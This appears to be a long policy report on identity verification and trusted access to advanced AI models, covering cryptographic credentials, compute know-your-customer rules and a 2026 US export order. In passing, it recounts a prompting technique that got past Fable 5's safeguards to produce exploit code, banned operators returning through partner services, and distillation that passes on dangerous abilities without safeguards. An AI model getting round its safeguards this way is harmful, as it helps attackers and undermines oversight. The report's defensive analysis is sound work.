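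All of the bird flu researcher's exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers blocked high-risk work on the better models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and planning, and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate is plausible because those models could not do biology at an expert's level. The case is a small piece of evidence that pushing someone onto a weaker model has some value even when it doesn't stop them.

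That benefit shrinks as open models catch up, and fraudulent accounts help them catch up. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in the Alibaba campaign between May and July 2026, and says that Alibaba used such material to train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous biological or cybersecurity abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, but it did not gain Claude's safeguards.

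The access programmes check people who ask for exploits or virology, but this leaves a gap. A company that wants to copy a model's reasoning can ask harmless programming questions from thousands of ordinary accounts, without applying to any programme, and still end up with a model that helps attackers. Closing the gap would mean checking far more customers, most of whom have no interest in anything dangerous.

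SecureBio proposes a national standard under which unverified users would not get access to advanced biological capabilities by default. At present each company decides for itself, and some release their models openly. A common standard would make it harder for misusers to find a laxer company among those that have to follow it. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and a developer in another country could ignore it.

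### Does a check have to be perfect?

An imperfect check may still make misuse harder, deter some people, help keep banned users out and leave evidence for investigators. All four effects are plausible, but nobody has published measurements of any of them for AI access programmes.

The least doubtful effect of identity checks is that they make misuse harder, since obtaining a false passport takes more effort than typing a false claim. The evidence that added difficulty changes behaviour comes from other safeguards. Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its classifiers, and the bird flu researcher gave up hope of using a stronger model for the same reason. It is reasonable to expect a similar response to an identity check, but nobody has published how much effort or money it takes to get past one, or how many attackers this has deterred.

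Deterrence is harder to measure because people who decide not to apply leave no record. If suspicious requests fall after a check begins, criminals might have lost interest or moved to another model. In the company-formation experiment, mentioning penalties did not make firms ask for documents, possibly because the firms did not expect anyone to enforce the rules. A selfie check may likewise fail to deter criminals who doubt that a developer would ever call the police.

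A developer could learn more by introducing a new check in stages. If it introduced the check in ten countries in March and ten similar ones in June, comparing the two groups in April and May would give a fair estimate of the check's effect on its own service. It would still need help from other developers to find out where the users who left had gone.

Bans alone don't reliably keep misusers out. After Anthropic closed the accounts in the chikungunya case in May 2026, the operator was back within days. Within weeks the same people were developing their platform on ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and their customers continued to reach Claude through partner services. A ban on a verified person should last longer than a ban on an email address, which is easy to replace, if the provider lets each person verify only one account or organisation, as OpenAI does on its API. A banned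 user would then have to find another willing person or a convincing forgery. This probably helps, but the case shows only how badly bans work without it.

Traceability has the strongest argument behind it but the least direct evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes identity checks for customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. The cloud company would log each customer's use under a verified identity. These logs, together with audits, would make access "traceable, auditable, and revocable". The same reasoning applies to Claude or Daybreak. Stored requests may lead the developer to the right account, and a verified account should lead the police to a person or company.

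In the September cases, stored conversations and connection records let Anthropic link accounts to one another and, in several of them, to an institution. Anthropic does not describe using a passport to identify anyone. A verified name would probably have saved time, but it might also have led to a reseller or a victim of identity theft. Its value also depends on the country, because police can question a suspect in Ohio much more easily than a scientist at a military institute whose government approves of the work.

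The developers could settle some of this fairly cheaply. They could publish how many applicants they refuse, how many members they remove for misuse, and how the misuse came to light. They could also let an independent group apply under invented identities, as GAO did, and publish how many passed. If 100 such applicants all failed, the true pass rate for applicants like them would probably be below 3 per cent. If 1,000 all failed, it would probably be below 0.3 per cent. The test would have to include invented companies as well as invented people, and it would still not show whether the checks stop a real virologist with genuine documents who intends misuse.

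## Could professionals prove their standing without handing over an identity document?

Existing cryptography would let a virologist prove to an AI developer that she works at an accredited institute and has approval for her project, without giving her name. She can't do so yet, because OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a government document and few employers issue credentials that software can check. Many security researchers also have no employer or professional body that could issue such a credential. A developer also has less power to act against a misuser whose name it doesn't know.

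### Issuer, holder and verifier

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that its holder can show to others, who can check the signature. The main standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes three main roles (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024). The issuer, such as a hospital, signs a statement about someone and sends it to the holder. The holder keeps it, usually in a wallet app on a phone. The verifier, which here would be the AI developer, checks it.

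The hospital signs with a private number and publishes a matching public one, much as a hardware security key does at sign-in. Anyone can use the public number to confirm that the hospital signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The developer doesn't have to contact the hospital, so the hospital need not learn where its employee used the credential. By contrast, when someone signs in to a website with an employer's account, the employer knows which services they use, as Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* points out.

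A valid signature proves who made a statement, but Sporny and colleagues warn that it "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". A careless hospital could validly sign a false job title. The developer therefore has to decide which issuers to trust, just as Anthropic now decides which registries and certificates to accept.

### Showing part of a credential

Someone who shows an employee badge reveals everything printed on it. Selective disclosure lets the holder choose which details to share. In one common method, the hospital's software combines each detail with its own random number and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if the detail changes. The hospital then signs the list of fingerprints. To reveal her job but not her name, the virologist sends the signed list, her job title and the random number that goes with it. The developer recomputes that fingerprint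 and finds it on the list. The list also contains the fingerprint of her name, but the developer can't discover the name by trying likely ones because it doesn't have the random number that goes with it.

This hides her name but still lets others track her. The signed list is the same each time she uses it, so two developers who compared records would see that they had the same user. The hospital would recognise the list too. W3C's standard uses the term "unlinkable disclosure" for a method that stops verifiers from matching their records this way.

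Unlinkable disclosure often relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would guess right half the time, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

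Software can do the same with numbers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sketches a version in which the issuer keeps a list of public numbers, one for each person it has approved, and each person holds the matching private number. The holder's software proves that the private number matches an entry on the list without revealing which one.

### The virologist's application

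Suppose a hospital virologist wants fuller answers about an approved vaccine project. In an invented but technically feasible system, she would get access like this:

1. Her hospital signs a credential that contains her name, post and an expiry date, and ties it to a secret number on her phone.
2. The hospital's biosafety committee signs a second credential, which gives the type of work it has approved and an end date, and ties it to the same secret number.
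3. An accreditation body publishes a list of accredited institutes and the public numbers that go with their signatures.
4. The developer asks for proof and sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
5. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that an institute on the list employs her, that the approval covers this type of work, that neither credential has expired, and that both belong to the same secret number.

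The shared secret number stops her from combining evidence of her own job with a colleague's approval. If the proof is valid, the developer records an entitlement on her account, as it would after a passport check.

| | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The developer learns | that someone at an accredited institute has current approval for this type of work, and whatever she types into the model |
| The hospital learns | her name, post and project, which it knew already, but not where or when she uses the credentials |
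| Neither learns | which employee owns the account, even if they compare records; whether she or someone else is typing; what she intends |

How well this hides her depends on how many other people fit the description. If 200 accredited institutes each have 10 people with this type of approval, she is one of 2,000. If the developer insists on knowing the institute, she is one of 10, and the title of her project would probably identify her. This is a serious limitation in biology, where a developer may need to read the proposal to spot a dangerous project. She could stay anonymous only if the developer left that review to her hospital's committee.

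She could also reveal her identity by paying with her own credit card or signing up with her work email. Even if she did neither, her writing might identify her. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, took real conversations with AI models, removed the users' identities, and tried to match them to earlier conversations by known users. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers who used coding agents, and for at most about 10 per cent of general chatbot users. At these settings, the method also wrongly matched a conversation for up to 10 per cent of people who weren't among the known users.

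The group of programmers was small, and one correct match among several wrong ones may not be enough to identify somebody. But software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their authors made almost no difference, and a professional who returns to the same specialised problems probably resembles the programmers more than the general users. An anonymous credential may therefore not hide the virologist from Anthropic if she used Claude under her own name last year.

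### What exists in 2026

The W3C standard for verifiable credentials is ready. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported the completion of version 2.0 in May 2025, and W3C's *First Public Working Draft* of version 2.1 followed in April 2026. However, few organisations use such credentials, and some of the systems that could supply the virologist's proof are much further along than others.

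**Mobile driving licences** are signed licences on a phone, and holders can generally share selected details from them. They could replace the photographed passport but don't show the holder's occupation. According to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*, photographed documents still dominate outside the EU and a few American states. Anthropic refused all digital and mobile IDs in its August 2026 guidance. That makes sense if the check relies on a camera, because a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake. If Persona's software checked the licence's digital signature instead, a mobile licence would be harder to forge than a plastic one.

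The **EU Digital Identity Wallet** is a planned phone app for identity cards, driving licences, education records and other documents. The European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted* says the law behind it took effect in May 2024 and requires every member state to offer a wallet by 2026. The deadline is 24 December, and only three of the 27 countries had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets.

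Some services will have to accept the wallet. The exact scope of this duty still depends on further EU and national rules, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from RIA, Estonia's information system authority. It's therefore unclear whether an AI developer would have to accept it. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, as Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports.

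**University logins.** Many universities already let staff sign in to outside services with their university accounts, through networks such as eduGAIN. CINECA's *Passport is the glue between the researcher, data and computing*, from an international project on sharing health data, explains that each login can carry the researcher's current affiliation. If she leaves the university, the service can find out the next time she signs in. A university can often send a pseudonym instead of a name, so a developer could use this system without waiting for new wallets. But staff status doesn't distinguish a virologist from a librarian, and the university would see which services its staff used.

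**GA4GH Passports** come closest to the virologist's second credential. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) designed them for human genetic data, which researchers often need permission to use. A passport is a collection of signed "visas". GA4GH's *Researcher Identities* describes visas for a researcher's role, affiliation and permission to use particular data. One visa might confirm that the holder is a genuine researcher, which is enough for some datasets. Another might confirm that a committee has approved the holder's application for a more sensitive dataset. In one system that GA4GH describes, a researcher with approval for data in the European Genome-phenome Archive can use the passport to analyse the data in a cloud service.

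GA4GH Passports show that one organisation can give a scientist access to its system based on another organisation's decision about her. They are designed to link a known researcher to her permissions, so they don't make her anonymous. An AI developer could borrow the format for project approvals, but a committee that judged whether someone may study patients' genomes hasn't judged whether that person should get help with a dangerous virus.

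### Proving only that you are a person

In 2024, Adler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed a more modest "personhood credential", which proves only that its holder is a real person. They were mainly worried that AI would let one person run thousands of convincing fake accounts.

Adler and colleagues' proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that the holder appear to each online service under a separate pseudonym. Nobody can connect these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services work together. The issuer could rely on passports, fingerprints or people vouching for one another. Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers, so that no single institution could decide who counts as a person online.

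A personhood credential doesn't prove that someone is a virologist, is honest or is authorised to test a network. It also doesn't prove that the holder is using the account, since a person can pass the check and hand the account to an AI agent. It would therefore be a poor basis for granting access to exploit development. Its main use for AI developers would be against mass sign-ups, such as the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot.

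However, people may sell their credentials cheaply. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which proposes a similar system based on the EU wallet, cites Mehta's research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks including credential fraud. The median payment was 25 dollars. If a borrowed credential cost the same, 5,380 would cost about 134,500 dollars, which a large AI company could easily afford.

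Others object to the idea itself. Futurism's *CAPTCHAs Becoming Useless as AI Gets Smarter, Scientists Warn* called it a "hugely imperfect solution" for anybody concerned about mass surveillance. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that people who have no practical way to refuse such a check haven't really consented to it. It also notes that any way of recognising people will probably leave someone out. Systems that scan irises, for example, exclude people who don't have one.

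*Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design would exclude anyone who lives outside the EU or lacks a suitable phone. The design would also give governments a new power, because a state that cancelled someone's digital identity would stop them from getting new tokens for other websites.

The most private systems are also at an early stage of development. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), which compared existing systems as part of a user study, lists two that use cryptographic proofs, DECO and CANDID, as proofs of concept.

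### Banning someone without knowing their name

A developer that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person can't ban that person or tell the police whom to look for. This is a strong objection to anonymous credentials, because traceability is one of the best reasons for checking identity. Designers of these credentials have three main replies, each of which gives up some privacy or control.

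The simplest is a stable pseudonym for each developer. The holder's phone combines her secret number with the developer's name and scrambles the result:

pseudonym = scramble(secret number, developer's name)

The same person always gets the same pseudonym at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI, and nobody can derive the secret number from a pseudonym. If Anthropic bans the pseudonym, the user can't get around the ban by opening a new account with the same credential. She loses some privacy, because all her requests to Anthropic now form a single history, and a longer history is easier to recognise. Because the pseudonyms differ, OpenAI can't tell that Anthropic has banned the same person, so the developers can't warn each other about her.

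Lost phones are a problem too. If the hospital gives the virologist a replacement credential with a new secret number, she also gets a new pseudonym. A banned user could therefore claim to have lost their phone and start again. The hospital can prevent this by keeping a record that lets it cancel the old credential or restore the old secret, but then it holds more information about the virologist. Adler and colleagues suggest that an issuer could instead let credentials expire quickly and make people wait for new ones. An honest scientist who broke her phone might then lose access for a month.

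The hospital, as issuer, can also revoke a credential, which means cancelling it before it expires. This works well when the hospital knows the reason, such as the virologist's resignation, but badly when the developer discovers the misuse. The developer knows only a pseudonym, which the hospital can't match to an employee. Letting the hospital keep a record of the match would fix this, but the hospital could then find out which accounts its staff had.

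The third reply is to hold the identity in escrow. The virologist's phone encrypts her name so that only an independent agent can read it, and proves to the developer that the encrypted name matches her credential. The developer stores the encrypted name, and the agent decrypts it if a court orders it. To make abuse harder, five agents could each hold part of the key, with any three needed to decrypt a name.

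Escrow is the only one of these methods that can help the police identify a person, but it makes the virologist's anonymity depend on the agents, their security and the courts that can give them orders. It would hide a researcher's name from people who are merely curious, but if a software company sued, a judge could order the agents to reveal it.

Persona already holds the passport images and could act as an escrow agent. It would tell Anthropic only that an applicant had passed, and would release her name only under agreed conditions. The applicant would still hand over a document, but fewer people could connect her name with her work. This would require new contracts but no new cryptography, so developers could adopt it sooner than a fully anonymous system.

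### Professions without an issuer

Many security researchers have no equivalent of the virologist's hospital and biosafety committee to sign their credentials. They don't need a licence to look for software flaws, as doctors do to practise medicine, and those who hunt bug bounties alone have no employer to confirm their job.

The best candidate in her case may be the bounty platform that pays her. It could sign a statement that the holder has had 12 reports accepted in the past two years. The statement wouldn't have to include her legal name, so a researcher who works under a handle could use her record without connecting that handle to her name. The platform would first need a reason to take on the work and the risk, and it would have to prevent people from selling old accounts with good records. Even then, like an exam certificate, the statement would prove skill but not good intentions.

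*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does not need a willing issuer. The user supplies data that software can trace to its source, such as email from a particular company, and a language model in a trusted environment reads it. The system issues a credential that contains only the model's conclusion. For the bounty hunter, the model might read the platforms' emails about accepted reports and conclude that she is an active researcher. The developer would see that conclusion but not her emails. The prototype works with financial, health, email and code data.

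This has some of the same weakness as an in-band claim, because a language model again evaluates text that the applicant may have influenced. A dishonest applicant could arrange genuine emails that mislead the model, perhaps by setting up a friendly company with its own bounty programme. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as one of two main threats. The other is that whoever chooses the model could pick one that secretly reveals more about the user than it should. They tested both threats on a credential that certifies expertise in a product, using real financial data. Security research is probably a harder case, because attackers have more to gain from fooling the model.

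### One approval for several developers

The solo bounty hunter who wants access to both Claude and OpenAI's models has to apply twice, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona. A shared credential could let her apply only once.

An identity service might sign a statement that a professional had passed a check at a certain level. Developers could all use that statement and still apply their own rules about countries, types of work and access. W3C's standard assumes this arrangement. The professional would not have to photograph their passport again for each developer, but each developer would still review them.

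An agreement between AI companies to recognise each other's approvals would save more work but be harder to reach. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers don't match, so a company's approval for Daybreak Red wouldn't correspond exactly to Red Team Access. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to settle who was responsible if one approved an impostor who then misused the other's model.

A shared decision would change who gets through as well. Suppose four developers each run an independent check that admits 2 per cent of malicious applicants and rejects 20 per cent of honest ones. The table compares this with a single check that all four accept:

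| | Four separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants who get in somewhere | 7.8% | 2% |
| Malicious applicants who get in everywhere | almost none | 2% |
| Honest applicants whom every developer rejects | 0.16% | 20% |

A shared check makes it harder for an attacker who needs only one capable model, because they get one chance instead of four. It can also shut out many more honest applicants. Out of 10,000, a shared check would leave 2,000 with no access anywhere, compared with 16 under separate checks. The true difference would be smaller, because real checks that rely on the same supplier aren't independent.

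Developers could share bans in a similar way. If the formula for the pseudonym used the name of a group of developers instead of a single company, each person would have the same pseudonym at every company in the group, and a ban at one could apply at the rest. The developers could then combine a person's separate histories into one, and a mistaken ban would apply across the whole group. A shared system would therefore need a much better appeals process than the one OpenAI's users described in August.

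## Who decides who is trusted, and what do governments require?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets trusted access to their models, under rules they write themselves. As of December 2026, no American law requires either company to check a user's identity before helping with an exploit or a virus. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, and two weeks later it approved a list of organisations that could use one of them again.

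### What the law requires

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets AI companies work with the government on releasing their most capable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, describes this collaboration as voluntary. American sanctions law forbids companies to serve certain people and organisations, but it doesn't require AI developers to ask users for a passport.

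China comes closer to a general identity requirement. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" have required services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or an identity card. The rules apply whatever the user asks for, so they link an account to a name but don't establish whether its owner is, for example, a penetration tester.

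The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but lets them choose how. The accompanying code of practice lists restricting access to vetted users as one possible measure.

The main American measures check different people:

| Measure | Who gets checked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes | People and organisations that want fuller help from a model | Company policy |
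| Cloud proposal of January 2024 | Foreign customers who rent computers | Proposed, not finalised |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals who use either model | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| Rule on remote use of advanced chips | Companies that rent a lot of computing power | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Checks on people who rent computing power

Most legal work on know-your-customer rules for AI concerns companies that rent out computing power rather than those whose AI models answer users' questions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The companies would also keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

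Egan and Heim chose cloud computing partly because access to it is easy to withdraw. Once a chip has left the country, the government can't get it back or control its use, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Cloud companies also bill by the hour, so they already track how long each customer uses their chips. Those hours are easy to convert into the total number of calculations, which is how Egan and Heim would set the threshold.

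Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). Each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the customer keeps them 40 per cent busy:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

Suppose a criminal asks a finished model for an exploit. If the model does 200 billion calculations for each word or piece of a word, and the answer is 10,000 pieces long, the request takes 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations. The training run is about five billion times as large, so a threshold designed to detect it would miss the request. Egan and Heim's proposal excludes the computing power used to run finished models.

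### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The US Department of Commerce had been working on a similar rule since 2021. On 19 January of that year, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, launching attacks from them and then moving to new ones. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

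*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. The companies would have to verify only foreign customers, using methods they could largely design themselves. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome.

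The proposal deals with shell companies better than a match with a company register does, because cloud companies would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. But if five foreigners each owned a fifth of a customer, the check would cover only those with substantial control.

Its weak point is that a cloud company has to decide who is foreign before it verifies anyone, so a foreign hacker with a stolen American name and credit card might escape verification. The bureau asked the public whether the required details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. Some commenters on an earlier draft had already warned that malicious users were "savvy enough to avoid identity verification".

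The proposal has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. The 2021 order is still in effect, since a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited it in March without mentioning any revocation. The government could therefore still finish the proposal's rules on verifying customers.

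Even if it did, the rule would probably not reach someone who only chats with Claude, because it covers services on which customers can run software of their choice, and a person typing a question into a chatbot doesn't choose what software runs.

### The chip rule of November 2026

A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. Export rules already limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. The new rule is meant to close this gap, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

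*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them.

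Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. To comply, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, much as a bank does. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a similar condition in a January 2026 rule that lets exporters seek approval to sell some advanced chips to China if they have know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards.

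These rules are based on where a large customer has its headquarters. None of them requires checking whether a user has permission to attack a server or a good reason to study a toxin, and none covers a criminal in Ohio with a $20 subscription.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country.

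Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

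Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it couldn't obey the order selectively and shut off both models for everyone. An internet address may show that a user is in Texas, but not whether she is American or Canadian. The identity checks in the access programmes might not have established nationality either, because they accept driving licences, and American licences generally don't state citizenship.

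If Anthropic had verified every user's nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners. Nationality checks can therefore protect some users from a blanket ban, but they also make it practical for a government to exclude a whole nationality. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

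On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which refers to an annex listing the approved organisations. Their foreign employees could use the model too. Anthropic described the organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a "short-term step".

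The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the decision followed promises by Anthropic to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

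Anthropic disputes how much danger there was. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all the models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, an attacker cut off from Fable 5 could have got most of the same help from other models. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which had far stronger abilities, and the government may have had evidence it didn't publish.

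### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something. The department has often sent such letters to companies exporting chip technology to China, according to Just Security, an online journal of national security law. The department can send them privately, and at first it did not publish the order to Anthropic or the reasons for it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

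Mayer Brown identifies three legal difficulties. First, export law covers technology needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the letter didn't identify the item that required a Claude model. Second, the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Third, one of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

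Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, describes the order as a "significant new application" of export powers that raised questions for AI companies generally.

The November rule avoids much of this difficulty by requiring licences for chips, which export law plainly covers, rather than for a customer's use of them from abroad. It also repealed an unenforced 2025 category that would have controlled some models' weights.

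### Government review of applicants

Since July, Anthropic has again mostly decided for itself who can use its Mythos models. The main exception in security is Specialized Access, the tier for attack tests on systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say which agency takes part, what officials look for, or whether they can veto an applicant. It also built its access programme for dual-use biology research with the government.

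Nothing in the published terms suggests that a law requires these reviews, but calling them "voluntary" may overstate how free companies are to refuse. When Lutnick relaxed the order in June, he reserved a "right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. A company that has lost its two newest models overnight has a strong reason to consult officials about its riskiest customers.

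Government reviewers can help because they may know that a company belongs to a foreign intelligence service, or that an applicant doesn't run the power station it claims to run. An applicant rejected for such a reason may never learn why, and so can't correct a mistake.

### How a licensing system treats applicants

Laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola or other select agents already need the American government's permission. The laboratory registers with the health or agriculture department and names a responsible official. Each person who will have access must also pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security records. Approval lasts up to three years.

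The law's list of disqualifying facts includes a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and, for anyone who is not a permanent resident, citizenship of a country that the United States says sponsors terrorism. The government can also refuse people it reasonably suspects of links to terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

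A scientist who fails has 180 days to appeal in writing, and a laboratory that is refused registration has 30 days. If the department confirms its decision, either can go to court. However, officials may rely on evidence that the scientist never sees.

| | Select agents | Anthropic's security programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Disqualifying facts set out in law | Accepted evidence published, but approval not guaranteed | Basic conditions published, with broad factors for the rest |
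| Deadline for a decision | No fixed number of days in the regulations | Targets of two days and two weeks for the lower tiers, none for the highest | None |
| Reasons for refusal | Normally one of the listed facts, though some evidence may stay secret | No promise to give any | Support staff can't give details |
| Appeal | To the department, then to a court | A new application after seven days | No appeal that support staff can decide |

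Anthropic is faster than the select-agent system, at least on paper, and says more about what a good application contains. But neither company gives applicants the right to an outside review of a refusal. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate much more than one that submitted everything and doesn't know why it was refused.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies. A select-agent refusal bars a scientist from the organism entirely, while a rejected tester can still use the ordinary model and other tools. Select-agent decisions also depend mostly on whether something disqualifies a person, which is easier to define in advance than whether a small company's plans are believable.

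### Should the developer decide?

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know the most about the risk. Anthropic's staff can see how Mythos responds to requests, which requests its classifiers stop and what approved users do afterwards. Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic replaced its single level of security access with three tiers within months, and a public agency might have taken longer.

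OpenAI and Anthropic also have a lot to lose if they approve the wrong person. A hospital attacked with Claude's help might sue Anthropic, and the government might again restrict its models. OpenAI reduces its legal risk by shifting much of the liability to customers, who have no say in the rules. Its contracts make most approved organisations cover its losses if their access leads to a claim.

Developers also have a commercial interest in who is trusted. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also decides whether other security companies can build products on Mythos, and it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. There are good safety reasons for this, but a rival that Anthropic turned away couldn't independently check whether safety was the only reason.

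### Should a public body decide?

If being refused access can end someone's work, the decision resembles refusing a licence to practise, and people expect such decisions to follow published rules and allow appeals. A public body would also have powers that developers lack, such as searching criminal records, compelling a company to reveal its owners, and punishing a false application as a crime.

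After the June episode, Anthropic called for rules that are "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers", and for a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. SecureBio has similarly proposed a national standard on biological capabilities. Under both proposals, the state would set the rules, but officials would not have to read each tester's application.

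The events of June 2026 are also the best evidence against letting government decide. Lutnick acted by private letter, used nationality as a stand-in for danger, and cut off hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong. A licensing law could forbid most of that by setting criteria and requiring notice. Removing the government's conflict of interest would be harder, because intelligence agencies also use exploits and might prefer that some flaws go unfixed.

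Public licensing doesn't reliably catch insiders either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He kept working with anthrax there for years after the stricter rules took effect. He died in 2008, before any trial.

Still, the customer who objected to the June order could argue in court that the government had exceeded its powers. A tester whom OpenAI rejects has no comparable argument, because a private company can generally choose its customers.

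### Should a shared or independent body decide?

A body outside both the companies and the government could avoid some of these conflicts of interest. Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers of personhood credentials for a similar reason. In security, bodies such as CREST already do part of this job, and Anthropic accepts CREST accreditation as evidence.

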